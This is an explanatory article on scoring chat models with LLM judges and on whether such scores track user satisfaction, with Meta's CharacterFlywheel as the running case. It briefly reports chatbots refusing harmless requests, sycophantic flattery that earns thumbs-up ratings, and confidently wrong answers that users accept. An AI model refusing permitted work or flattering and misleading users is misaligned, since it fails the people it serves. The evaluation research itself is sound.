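# LLM judges on internal annotated traffic as a measure of user satisfaction with chat models

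## How a chat model is scored before release

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations. Companies that offer one to the public replace it often, and before releasing a new version, the developer wants to know whether people will like it better than the current one. A common way to find out is to prompt another language model, the *LLM judge*, to grade both versions' answers on a fixed set of conversations. These conversations may come from staff, contractors and testers, or from a sample of the product's logs. Once trained annotators have labelled them, they make up *internal annotated traffic*. The developer takes a better grade on this material as a sign of greater *user satisfaction*, meaning users' own judgment of how well the assistant met their needs.

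Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on evaluation datasets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users" (*Expanding on Sycophancy*, 2025). Its staff also talk to each candidate, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch faults that automatic scores miss.

### Why not simply ask the users?

The more direct method is an *A/B test*. The developer randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than noise is probably due to the model.

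*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing programme at Meta in which each experiment uses up traffic, competes for a limited number of slots and must run for seven days before anyone can read the result. A typical experiment there settles the comparison for only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to test. Running several tests on the same users helps only when the changes affect separate parts of the product, so it doesn't help teams compare two candidate models for one assistant.

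Live tests can compare only a few candidate models at a time. When Meta built a social chat model, it typically gave each arm of a test 10% of traffic for a week (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). At that size, ten arms use all the traffic, and one arm has to be the current model, so the company could test at most nine candidates a week, even if it suspended all its other experiments. Training produces candidates much faster than that. Each run leaves a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive stages), and each checkpoint can be paired with different system prompts (standing instructions that precede every conversation), so ten checkpoints and five system prompts make fifty candidates. A live test also exposes people to a model that may be worse than the current one, and it can't be run before a product launches because there are no users yet.

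Hence the appeal of an *offline score*, which is any score the developer can compute before users meet the candidate.

### One scoring run, step by step

A run begins with a set of prompts. Each prompt is the conversation up to the point where the model must answer, together with any standing instructions. To build their *curated set*, Nie and colleagues first filtered conversations for privacy and safety, then converted each prompt to a vector and removed near-duplicates whose vectors were close together. Finally, they adjusted the mix of languages, conversation lengths and user purposes to match either live traffic or a target fixed beforehand. They also kept evaluation prompts separate from training prompts, so that no model could score well by having trained on the prompts used to test it.

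Next, the old and new models answer the same prompts so that neither gets an easier set. Usually each model writes only the next answer in a fixed conversation, so the run contains no user reactions to either model.

The judge comes third, and *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) defines it as a function from an evaluation context to a probability distribution over a set of labels. The usual formats put different things into that context. In *pointwise* judging, the context is a question and one answer, and the label is a mark, say from 1 to 5. In *pairwise* judging, the context holds two answers, and the label is a win, a tie or a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds reference-guided judging, in which the judge also receives a reference answer for comparison. This suits factual questions better than small talk, where nobody can write the correct reply in advance.

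The judge is given the answers and a set of written criteria, called the *rubric*. Rubrics are often short in practice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a pointwise prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria, and the judge gives a single score from 0 to 100. A pairwise prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, though a judge may not follow them.

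An invented pairwise prompt for a social chat product might run:

> Compare two replies to the user's last message. Choose the one that better fits the character and better responds to what the user wanted. Do not reward length. Explain your judgment in one sentence, then give a verdict: A, B or tie.

Below the instructions the developer pastes the case. Here the character is a dry-humoured climbing coach, and the user has written that she froze halfway up the wall with everybody watching. Reply A offers five numbered breathing exercises. Reply B makes a joke about the coach's own worst fall and asks which hold she got stuck on. The judge might return:

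> Reply A is useful but reads like a leaflet, while reply B stays in character and picks up on her embarrassment. Verdict: B.

The fourth step turns thousands of such verdicts into one number. In a pairwise run, that number is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the new model's answer. Some developers count a tie as half a win, and others drop it. In a pointwise run, the number is an average score or a rate, such as the percentage of answers that the judge flags as preachy.

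Finally, the developer calculates the new model's win rate. Suppose it wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons with no ties. Its win rate is 54%, where two equally good models would each get 50%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 1000}$, or about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 51% to 57%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the new model is judged better. The interval accounts only for the random choice of prompts and would be just as narrow if the judge were grading the wrong thing.

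Many developers have a second automatic grader, the *reward model*, which is easy to confuse with an LLM judge. A judge is a language model working from a written rubric. A reward model has no rubric: the developer trains it on people's preference labels until it can put a number on any answer. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ in context $x$ is

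$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.7 differ by 0.5, which gives a probability of about 62%. Training adjusts $r$ so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. A reward model's main use is to steer the training of the chat model, but it can also compute win rates, and Nie and colleagues used theirs for both.

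### Measuring agreement

A developer can check a judge by giving it answers that annotators have already labelled and counting the matches. The raw percentage flatters the judge whenever one label is much commoner than the other. Take 100 answers which an annotator and a judge have each sorted into preachy and not preachy:

| | Annotator: preachy | Annotator: not preachy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
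| Judge: preachy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge: not preachy | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 80 answers. But a judge that never used the label "preachy" at all would also agree with this annotator on 80 answers, and it would be useless. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Both use the label "preachy" 20% of the time, so $p_e = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$, and kappa is $0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375$. For the judge that never uses that label, $p_e$ is also 0.80, so kappa is zero.

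What counts as an adequate kappa is partly a matter of judgment. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 that 0.21 to 0.40 be called "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". In *Interrater Reliability* (2012), written for medical researchers, McHugh argues that these labels are too generous and that anything under 0.60 is inadequate. McHugh also warns that kappa can overcorrect for chance agreement, because trained raters seldom guess in the way the formula assumes. In one laboratory comparison McHugh cites, raw agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555, and McHugh recommends computing both figures.

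Kappa handles two raters and unordered categories. Annotation projects often have more people than that, gaps where somebody skipped an item, and marks on a scale. For these cases there is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, a gap of three points counts as more disagreement than a gap of one. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers put ten items into two categories and agree on six. Their twenty labels were fourteen zeros and six ones, and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 44% of the time. The observers differed 40% of the time, so alpha is only 0.095, barely better than chance.

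Agreement figures corrected for chance can differ widely from raw ones, and chance does not always explain the difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a public collection of paired answers with human verdicts, and equates raw agreement of 85% with a kappa of about 0.48. It attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but the kappa formula gives 0.78 for those figures. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, probably ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a similar gap for agreement between human judges on the same benchmark, with 0.827 by simple accuracy and 0.478 by alpha. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which statistic it is and which items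 it covers.

A judge's agreement with itself, or *test-retest reliability*, is much weaker evidence of its quality, because a judge that always picked whichever answer came first would be perfectly repeatable.

### The running case: CharacterFlywheel

CharacterFlywheel is the process Meta used to repeatedly revise a social chat model. The model plays AI characters that users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. People talk to these characters more for entertainment and company than for information. Meta built the model on Llama 3.1, one of its general-purpose language models. Work began in January 2024 and produced 15 versions, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight that went to users afterwards. Nie and colleagues give two end dates for the work, April 2025 in their results and September 2025 in their introduction.

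Annotators assessed conversations from two sources. After finalising each version, the team opened it in an internal interface to data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists. Once the product was live, the team also logged real conversations and curated a sample. Annotators either read a finished conversation and assessed its last reply, or chatted with a character themselves and assessed each reply as it came. They answered set questions, which always included whether the reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock pattern. They also ranked alternative replies by how engaging they found them and rewrote poor ones.

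To score a version offline, the team combined public benchmarks, side-by-side comparisons by people, reward-model win rates and custom measures, some of which used LLM judges. The judges mostly graded replies on internal annotated traffic for traits such as a preachy tone or a breach of the character's instructions. On user traffic, the team relied more on *rule-based checks*, which are deterministic tests of the text, such as a count of its length, that don't need a model. However, judges also looked for false refusals in user traffic, and rules counted emojis in the internal set.

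Versions then went into A/B tests, which recorded *engagement*, meaning how often and how much people used the product. The team measured engagement in two ways, neither of which included users' opinions of their conversations. Breadth is the share of periods in which each user was active, averaged over all users in a test arm. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

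### From a better score to happier users

If a judge scores a new version above the old one on internal annotated traffic, a developer has to accept five premises to conclude that users will be more satisfied with it.

1. The judge agrees with the annotators. Given the same answers, it returns the labels that trained people would have given.
2. The annotators agree with the users. An annotator follows guidelines and usually reads somebody else's conversation. The user came with a need and knows whether the answer met it.
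3. The curated prompts stand for live traffic. A model that improves on the selected conversations also improves on those that people actually have.
4. The judge's errors fall equally on the models compared. If it wrongly flags five answers in every hundred from both versions, the error drops out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. If it makes that mistake only with the new version's style, the comparison is off by five points.
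5. The relation survives once the developer uses the score to choose and train models. Picking the best of fifty candidates favours those that the judge overrates as well as those that are good, and training on the score can push a model further in the same direction.

Even when premises 1 and 2 both seem well supported, the judge may be a weak measure of user satisfaction. If a judge matches annotators on 80% of yes-or-no labels, and annotators match users on 80%, the judge may match users on as few as 60%. If the two sets of disagreements are independent, the judge matches users on 68%.

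Li and colleagues divide a related problem into similar parts. Their scorer is a classifier trained to predict whether a user will return within six hours, and they want to know whether its scores forecast engagement in live experiments. For that to work, the training label must first represent the product outcome. The scorer must then respond to real differences between candidate assistants, and finally the test cases and the method of aggregating scores must preserve the differences that appear between the arms of an experiment. They argue that the order matters because later calibration cannot fix a label that represents the wrong outcome. For a developer interested in satisfaction, the warning also applies to the A/B test, since an experiment that records only engagement can confirm only a forecast of engagement.

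## What user satisfaction is and how it can be observed

User satisfaction is the user's own judgment of how well the assistant met their need. Two people can therefore send the same message, get the same reply and be satisfied to different degrees, because one wanted a quick answer and the other an explanation. Anyone who measures satisfaction also has to choose whether to measure it for one reply, a conversation or the whole product, and when to measure it, since a programmer who is pleased with some code at noon may no longer be pleased with it by evening.

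Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, treat dissatisfaction as a user's reaction to a reply they perceive as failing to meet their intent, preferences or needs, and they separate it from negative sentiment. A woman who writes that her diagnosis frightens her is expressing a negative feeling, but she may be quite satisfied with the assistant's explanation of it. The five-point scale in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also rates how well a reply meets the user's need. A reply gets 1 if it clearly fails to meet the need, 3 if it meets it only in part, and 5 if it fully meets or exceeds it. A score of 3 already counts as dissatisfied.

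### Four things that are easily mistaken for satisfaction

Developers often measure something close to satisfaction because it is easier to get. *Answer quality* is an informed outsider's assessment of the reply. *Task success* means that the user got done what they came to do. Engagement measures only use, and *long-term benefit* is whether people end up better off. In most conversations these probably go together, but it is easy to invent cases in which they come apart:

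| Case | User satisfied? | Good answer to an expert? | Task done? | Length of chat | Better off later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A father asks how much of his own leftover antibiotic to give a child. The assistant declines and tells him to ring a pharmacist. | No | Yes | No | Short | Yes |
| A student asks when a treaty was signed, gets a wrong year in a confident tone and says thanks. | Yes | No | No | Short | No |
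| A traveller needs fourteen messages to get one date changed in an itinerary. | No | No | Yes | Long | Hardly |
| A man asks for an angry message to his sister, likes the draft, sends it and regrets it. | At first | Perhaps | Yes | Short | No |

An expert grading the antibiotic chat would give full marks to a reply that the father resented. Researchers sometimes call the expert's view "satisfaction". In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) had eight trained evaluators rate replies from Naver Cue:, a Korean search assistant, for satisfaction. The evaluators considered relevance, informativeness, factual correctness, natural wording and safety. They hadn't asked the questions themselves, so their ratings measure answer quality rather than user satisfaction.

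The student's case is common. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to annotate 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. One of the three most common kinds of failure was a wrong answer that the assistant gave with complete confidence and the user accepted, and such a user may leave satisfied.

Long sessions can reflect either immersion or confusion (*BoRP*, 2026). *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. Some of that gap may arise because longer conversations give people more chances to complain. Even so, a developer who treated more turns as a sign of success would score many negative conversations as successes.

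Users can rate a conversation only on what they know at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated up or down, looking for a moderate or severe risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave conversations with such a risk a thumbs-up more often than average, even where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, and those transcripts often included expressions of regret.

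### Thumbs up and thumbs down

The thumbs button comes close to the definition because the user is judging a particular reply, but users rarely press it. In Nam and colleagues' sample, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns over nine weeks in 2025 and rated about 200 of them (0.6%). *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, reports a higher rate of 3% to 4% for a chatbot at Amazon, where users rated 58 of 1,413 questions in February and 212 of 6,616 in March. Most of those ratings were negative (48 in February and 181 in March).

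It doesn't follow that most of the chatbot's users were unhappy. Let $s$ be the share of replies that satisfied the user, $a$ the chance that a satisfied user rates, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If everybody who rates presses the button that matches their opinion, the positive share of ratings is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Amazon's rating counts are consistent with a chatbot that satisfied half its users, if dissatisfied users were five or six times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. They are also consistent with one that satisfied 80%, if dissatisfied users were about twenty times as likely to leave one. We can't tell from the ratings alone which satisfaction rate is closer to the truth.

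The level matters less when comparing two versions, because the version with more satisfied users also gets the larger share of thumbs-up as long as $a$ and $b$ stay fixed. But a new version can change how readily people rate. Suppose the old model satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of the satisfied and 10% of the dissatisfied rate. Its positive share is 29%. The new model satisfies only 75%, but its friendlier manner means that the share of dissatisfied users who rate falls to 7%. Its positive share is 30%, so it wrongly looks like an improvement. Because they are concerned about self-selection, Zhao and colleagues estimate the effect of model updates with a statistical model as well as from the raw ratings.

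### What users write next

People who never touch a rating button may still react in their next message. Nam and colleagues built a simple procedure to catch this:

1. Drop the opening message of each conversation, since it can't be a reaction to anything.
2. Ask a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to place each remaining message in one of five categories from extremely negative to extremely positive.
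3. Recheck the negative ones. Pasted error logs tend to look like anger, so a second prompt picks out the words that the developer wrote, and the model classifies those alone.
4. Turn the categories into scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and average them over the conversation.

The procedure assigned a score to 83% of turns, but most of those scores were neutral. It scored about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. Together, these non-neutral scores covered about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the share with a thumbs rating.

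To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers labelled 50 messages per category by hand, reading each one in context. They agreed at a kappa of 0.72 and settled their differences by discussion. The automatic label matched theirs for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If these groups are the model's own categories, a quarter of the messages it labelled neutral did express a reaction. Neutral messages made up about three quarters of all turns, so the procedure would have missed reactions in roughly 19% of turns, more than twice as many as it caught. The labels were significantly associated with users' thumbs ratings, but only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral message.

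An earlier paper, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used more specific cues. It gave GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error or asking for a revision. It found at least one of these signs in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations, with dissatisfaction more than twice as common as satisfaction. GPT-4 agreed with expert annotators at a kappa of 0.69 on satisfaction but only 0.50 on dissatisfaction. The lower agreement on dissatisfaction may be due to the cues themselves, since a request for a revision can be a complaint or just the next step in drafting a letter.

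Both studies checked whether outsiders read the message in the same way. Saito and colleagues ran a harder test on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Detectors had to pick out the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. They scored each detector by its average precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best detectors scored about 33%, so on average about two flags in three were wrong. GPT-5.1, shown only the user's message and no examples, scored 26%.

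A small trained detector that saw only the assistant's reply scored 32%, almost as well as the same detector given the user's follow-up message. The sample is small and the scores vary between splits of the data, but they suggest that many dissatisfied people write nothing that shows their dissatisfaction. Some complaints are easier to recognise next to the message before them. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". False alarms came from ordinary changes of subject.

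Follow-up messages are a much better guide to satisfaction when users have to write feedback whenever a reply is bad. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports stronger results than those above on a dataset with this rule, where adding the user's next message raised the accuracy of a satisfaction classifier from about 75% to about 95%. On conversations from a deployed system without the rule, the gain was modest, from 65 to 71 on a scale that combines precision and recall.

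The balance of praise and complaint also depends heavily on the users and what they are discussing. Google's developers wrote about seven negative messages for each positive one. ChatGPT's users had over four positive reactions for each negative one by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ChatGPT ratio was highest for conversations about self-expression and lowest for multimedia and technical help, so subject matter may explain part of the contrast. The classifiers also differed, and human judgment is an unreliable standard for checking either one. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that annotators in the ChatGPT study agreed on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13.

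### Users who don't complain

Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate how often conversations go wrong without the user showing it. Their annotating model found some failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. The 79% figure is high largely because the user sent only one message in 63% of the sample, and so had no opportunity to object. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, the share with no overt sign falls to 50%.

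Half is still a large share, but it doesn't measure hidden dissatisfaction, because the annotating model labelled the failures and some of those users may have been happy with what they got. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But each model wrote a single reply that no user saw, so nobody could have complained.

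More skilled users are also more willing to object. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of the failures that the least fluent users encountered were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent, who push back and refine their requests. Complaints will therefore come mainly from experienced users. If a new version attracts more of these users, complaints may rise even though the model serves nobody worse.

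### Regenerating, continuing and coming back

Most chat products have a regenerate button, which produces another answer to the same message. A user may press it because the first answer was bad or because they want several poems to choose from, and the log looks the same either way. Nam and colleagues mention a high regeneration rate only as a possible sign of struggle that others might test.

Continuing the conversation is just as ambiguous. Nie and colleagues recorded whether users of Meta's social chat model wrote again within ten minutes of a reply, and took a new message as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. That is reasonable for a character people talk to for company, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg and gets the right answer has no reason to write again.

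Even open frustration does not consistently make people leave sooner or stay longer. In the student ChatGPT logs studied in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), irritated messages were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop, while thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange. A conversation that ends may therefore have gone very well or very badly. Google's developers, by contrast, had their longest conversations when they were unhappy, perhaps because a broken build is harder to abandon than a homework question.

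Return visits avoid some of this, since few people keep coming back to a product that never helps them. But people also return out of habit, or because their employer provides nothing else. Nam and colleagues compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether that person used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Return visits are also slow to observe, which is why *BoRP* rejects them as a guide to rapid development.

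### What Meta found in its own signals

Besides continuation, Nie and colleagues collected "love" reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. When they trained models to predict whether a reply would draw each reaction, they encountered four distortions.

Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question early in a conversation but gave one to the concrete answer at the end. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured wordy answers over questions, even questions that had made a good answer possible.

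Thumbs-up ratings clustered at the end of conversations, among thank-yous and good-nights, so flattering language got credit that earlier replies had earned. The Meta team links this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between use cases such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could score well just by recognising the use case. Use case also affects raw totals, because a model version that draws more people into role-play can change the overall ratio without changing the quality of any reply.

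The predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little to the reply they were assessing. They would therefore underrate a good reply late in a conversation that had gone badly.

In a small study, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up correlated highly with the scores of a reward model that Meta had trained on annotators' preferences. This agreement is some reassurance, since the labels came from different people. It would be stronger evidence if the team had ruled out that both groups shared a taste for something like longer replies. Meta used the two signals to help choose training examples but did not train on them directly.

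### Asking people

In a survey, researchers can ask users directly how satisfied they are, and can reach people who never rate or complain, provided they answer surveys. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 active users of chat assistants in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*, recruiting mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the differences were not statistically significant.

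The three may still differ in how well they satisfy users, because only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, against 139 for ChatGPT. If the raters of Claude and ChatGPT are treated as separate samples, the data are compatible with a true gap of about a third of a point in either direction. Awan and colleagues add that a five-point scale may compress real differences, because most people who keep using a product are at least fairly content with it. The survey is too coarse to detect the sort of improvement one model update brings.

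The survey is more useful for showing what people care about besides the answer. ChatGPT's users rated interface design as their most important reason for choosing it, at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for speed and 3.55 for answer quality. For DeepSeek, the strongest reason was word of mouth. Claude's users rated its suitability for their work highest, with answer quality close behind, while Grok's users rated content policy highest. People who had used ChatGPT as their first assistant rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had come to it after another assistant rated it 2.82. Habit could explain that gap, but it could also exist because early users who disliked ChatGPT stopped using it.

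The survey also asked about frustrations and got 170 answers. Invented facts were the most common, with 38 mentions, followed by excessive refusals and filtering with 26 and forgotten context with 17. Usage limits and slow responses together had 29, or 17%. An LLM judge that reads only the text of a reply can't detect that it took forty seconds to arrive or that the user then hit a message cap. GitLab's *Calibrate LLM Judge for GL Documentation to be a better proxy* addresses the same problem in ratings from test sessions of the company's coding assistant. It proposes removing ratings in which the tester was reacting to a slow or stalled chat before comparing the rest with a judge's scores.

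### Choosing a yardstick for a judge

A developer who wants to test a judge against users' opinions has to pick one of these signals, and all of them contain errors. Random error in the signal makes a good judge look worse than it is. If thumbs or follow-up messages match users' real opinions in 80% of yes-or-no cases, a judge that identified every user's opinion correctly would agree with the signal only 80% of the time.

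Systematic error in a user signal can raise a judge's agreement with it. If users tend to give a thumbs-up during a warm goodbye, a judge that favors warm goodbyes will often agree with them, and may do so more often than a judge that correctly credits the clarifying question ten turns earlier. High agreement with a user signal is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate, unless the developer knows how the signal is biased and can check that the judge doesn't share the bias. Asking a random sample of users right after a conversation how well the assistant had met their need would come closest to the definition of satisfaction, though it would still miss users who left before answering.

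## Whether judges agree with annotators and with users

Researchers have compared judges with annotators much more often than with users, because annotators are easier to recruit. Even data labelled "user satisfaction" may come from people other than the user, as the ratings of Naver's search assistant did. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested satisfaction detectors on three datasets that also relied on outside raters, since each label averages several ratings although each conversation had only one user. Good performance on such data is evidence that a judge agrees with annotators, but doesn't test whether it agrees with users.

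### Judges against annotators

The best-known result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role-play and mathematics. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers and had GPT-4 grade the same pairs. Because GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

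A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no more perceptive than a human. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer model A's answer in every pair. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random annotator on 80%. That judge would give model A a 100% win rate, although 20% of annotators prefer the other model's answer in each pair.

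Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for models far apart. Successive versions of one product are usually similar, so a developer comparing them can expect agreement near 70%, while guessing would give 50%. The 2023 result looks even weaker after correcting for chance. *Rating Roulette* reports an alpha of 0.40 between GPT-4 and the human voters on MT-Bench, compared with 0.48 among the humans.

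Newer judges can match annotators about as closely as annotators match each other, at least on some material. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations with task-performing agents were. The human raters' rank correlation with one another was 0.85, and the judges' correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5. But a language model played the users, so there was no real user satisfaction to measure. The human ratings also separated completed tasks from failed ones slightly worse than chance.

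Other tasks still show a gap, and the usual way of measuring it favours the judge. Researchers tend to compare a judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare one person with another. The median is steadier than any single rating, so it is easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead scored each human rater against the median of the others on three software benchmarks, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. By this measure, the best judge from each original study agreed less with people than people did with each other, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

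Whether a judge agrees with annotators can also depend on which annotators are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for the same four qualities. The largest judge in the study correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's marks correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their marks varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, and the experts' marks predicted them no better than the judge's did.

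Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right, but the result shows that annotators can agree with each other about something other than what the developer wants to know. A developer who reports only high agreement between annotators has not ruled this out.

Judges and annotators may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), clinicians and LLM judges checked a medical chatbot's answers for missing information. When both found an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their concerns were entirely different. A developer who relied on the judge's explanations would often fix a different problem from the one clinicians considered most important.

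### BoRP: reading a score from the model's internal states

The evidence closest to a chat product's own traffic comes from Alibaba's Qwen unit. In *BoRP*, experts scored 700 production sessions from 1 to 5 and agreed with each other at an alpha above 0.90. Two prompted judges, Qwen3-14B and the larger Qwen3-Max, reached 0.62 and 0.73 against those scores. For some models, the result depended heavily on the prompt. The older Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.57 when it returned only a number and 0.25 when it had to write its reasons first.

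The team's own method is a *probe*, which takes a score from the numbers inside a language model without having the model write anything. With Qwen3-14B as the underlying model, it reached 0.80. It works as follows:

1. Add the scoring instructions and the rubric to a conversation, and end the text with the score 5. Make a second copy that ends with the score 1.
2. Run the model over each copy and record its internal state at the last token. In Qwen3-14B this state is a list of 5,120 numbers.
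3. Subtract one list from the other. Both copies contain the same conversation, so most of what reflects its topic should cancel, leaving mainly the model's reaction to a high score as opposed to a low one.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the experts' scores from these differences, using partial least squares, a method that looks for the few directions in the data that vary most closely with the score. The regression also uses the size of the difference and its distance from the average difference.

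Most sessions had middling scores, so a regression trained on the original mix learned to predict middling scores. The team therefore removed some of the typical sessions and repeated the unusual ones. Without this step, alpha fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

Part of the probe's lead may come from learning these particular experts' habits. In each round of testing, it was trained on four fifths of the labelled sessions, while the prompted judges had only the rubric. A developer with 700 good labels still has a reason to train a probe on them.

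The experts agreed very closely, probably because they were scoring reactions that most readers can recognise. Their rubric gives 5 when the user praises the answer, 4 when the user carries on with a related question, 2 when the user corrects the assistant or repeats the question, and 1 for insults or total rejection. But none of the users said how satisfied they were, and someone who left disappointed without a word would probably get a 3. The 0.80 figure therefore measures agreement with experts about visible reactions. It also doesn't apply to offline scoring, where the candidate model answers a fixed prompt and no user has reacted yet.

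*BoRP* also had judges rate the verbosity of answers in HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers, from 1 for the most concise to 5 for the longest. Qwen3-Max had an alpha of only 0.15, compared with 0.70 for the probe, but its ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ones, so it ranked answers by wordiness fairly well but used the scale differently. The paper treats the weak scores of prompted judges as a sign of verbosity bias, although the judges were rating wordiness rather than quality.

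Correlation and alpha can differ widely on the same scores. If people score three answers 1, 2 and 3 for wordiness and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but alpha is exactly 0 when the scores are treated as numbers. This judge overstates how wordy the answers are, but that doesn't show whether it prefers wordy answers. To test whether judges favour long answers, researchers have to vary length while keeping the substance fixed, as later experiments do.

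### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree with each other, which leaves no common opinion for a judge to match. When six raters scored how well each text in He and colleagues' set of code-change descriptions captured the change, all six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases. Predicting what someone else would like is even harder. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and chose the one whose system the user would find more satisfying, or rated them about the same. The annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time (kappa 0.19) and with two LLM judges 59% of the time (kappa 0.34). The higher agreement with the judges may again reflect a judge's ability to settle on the more common opinion.

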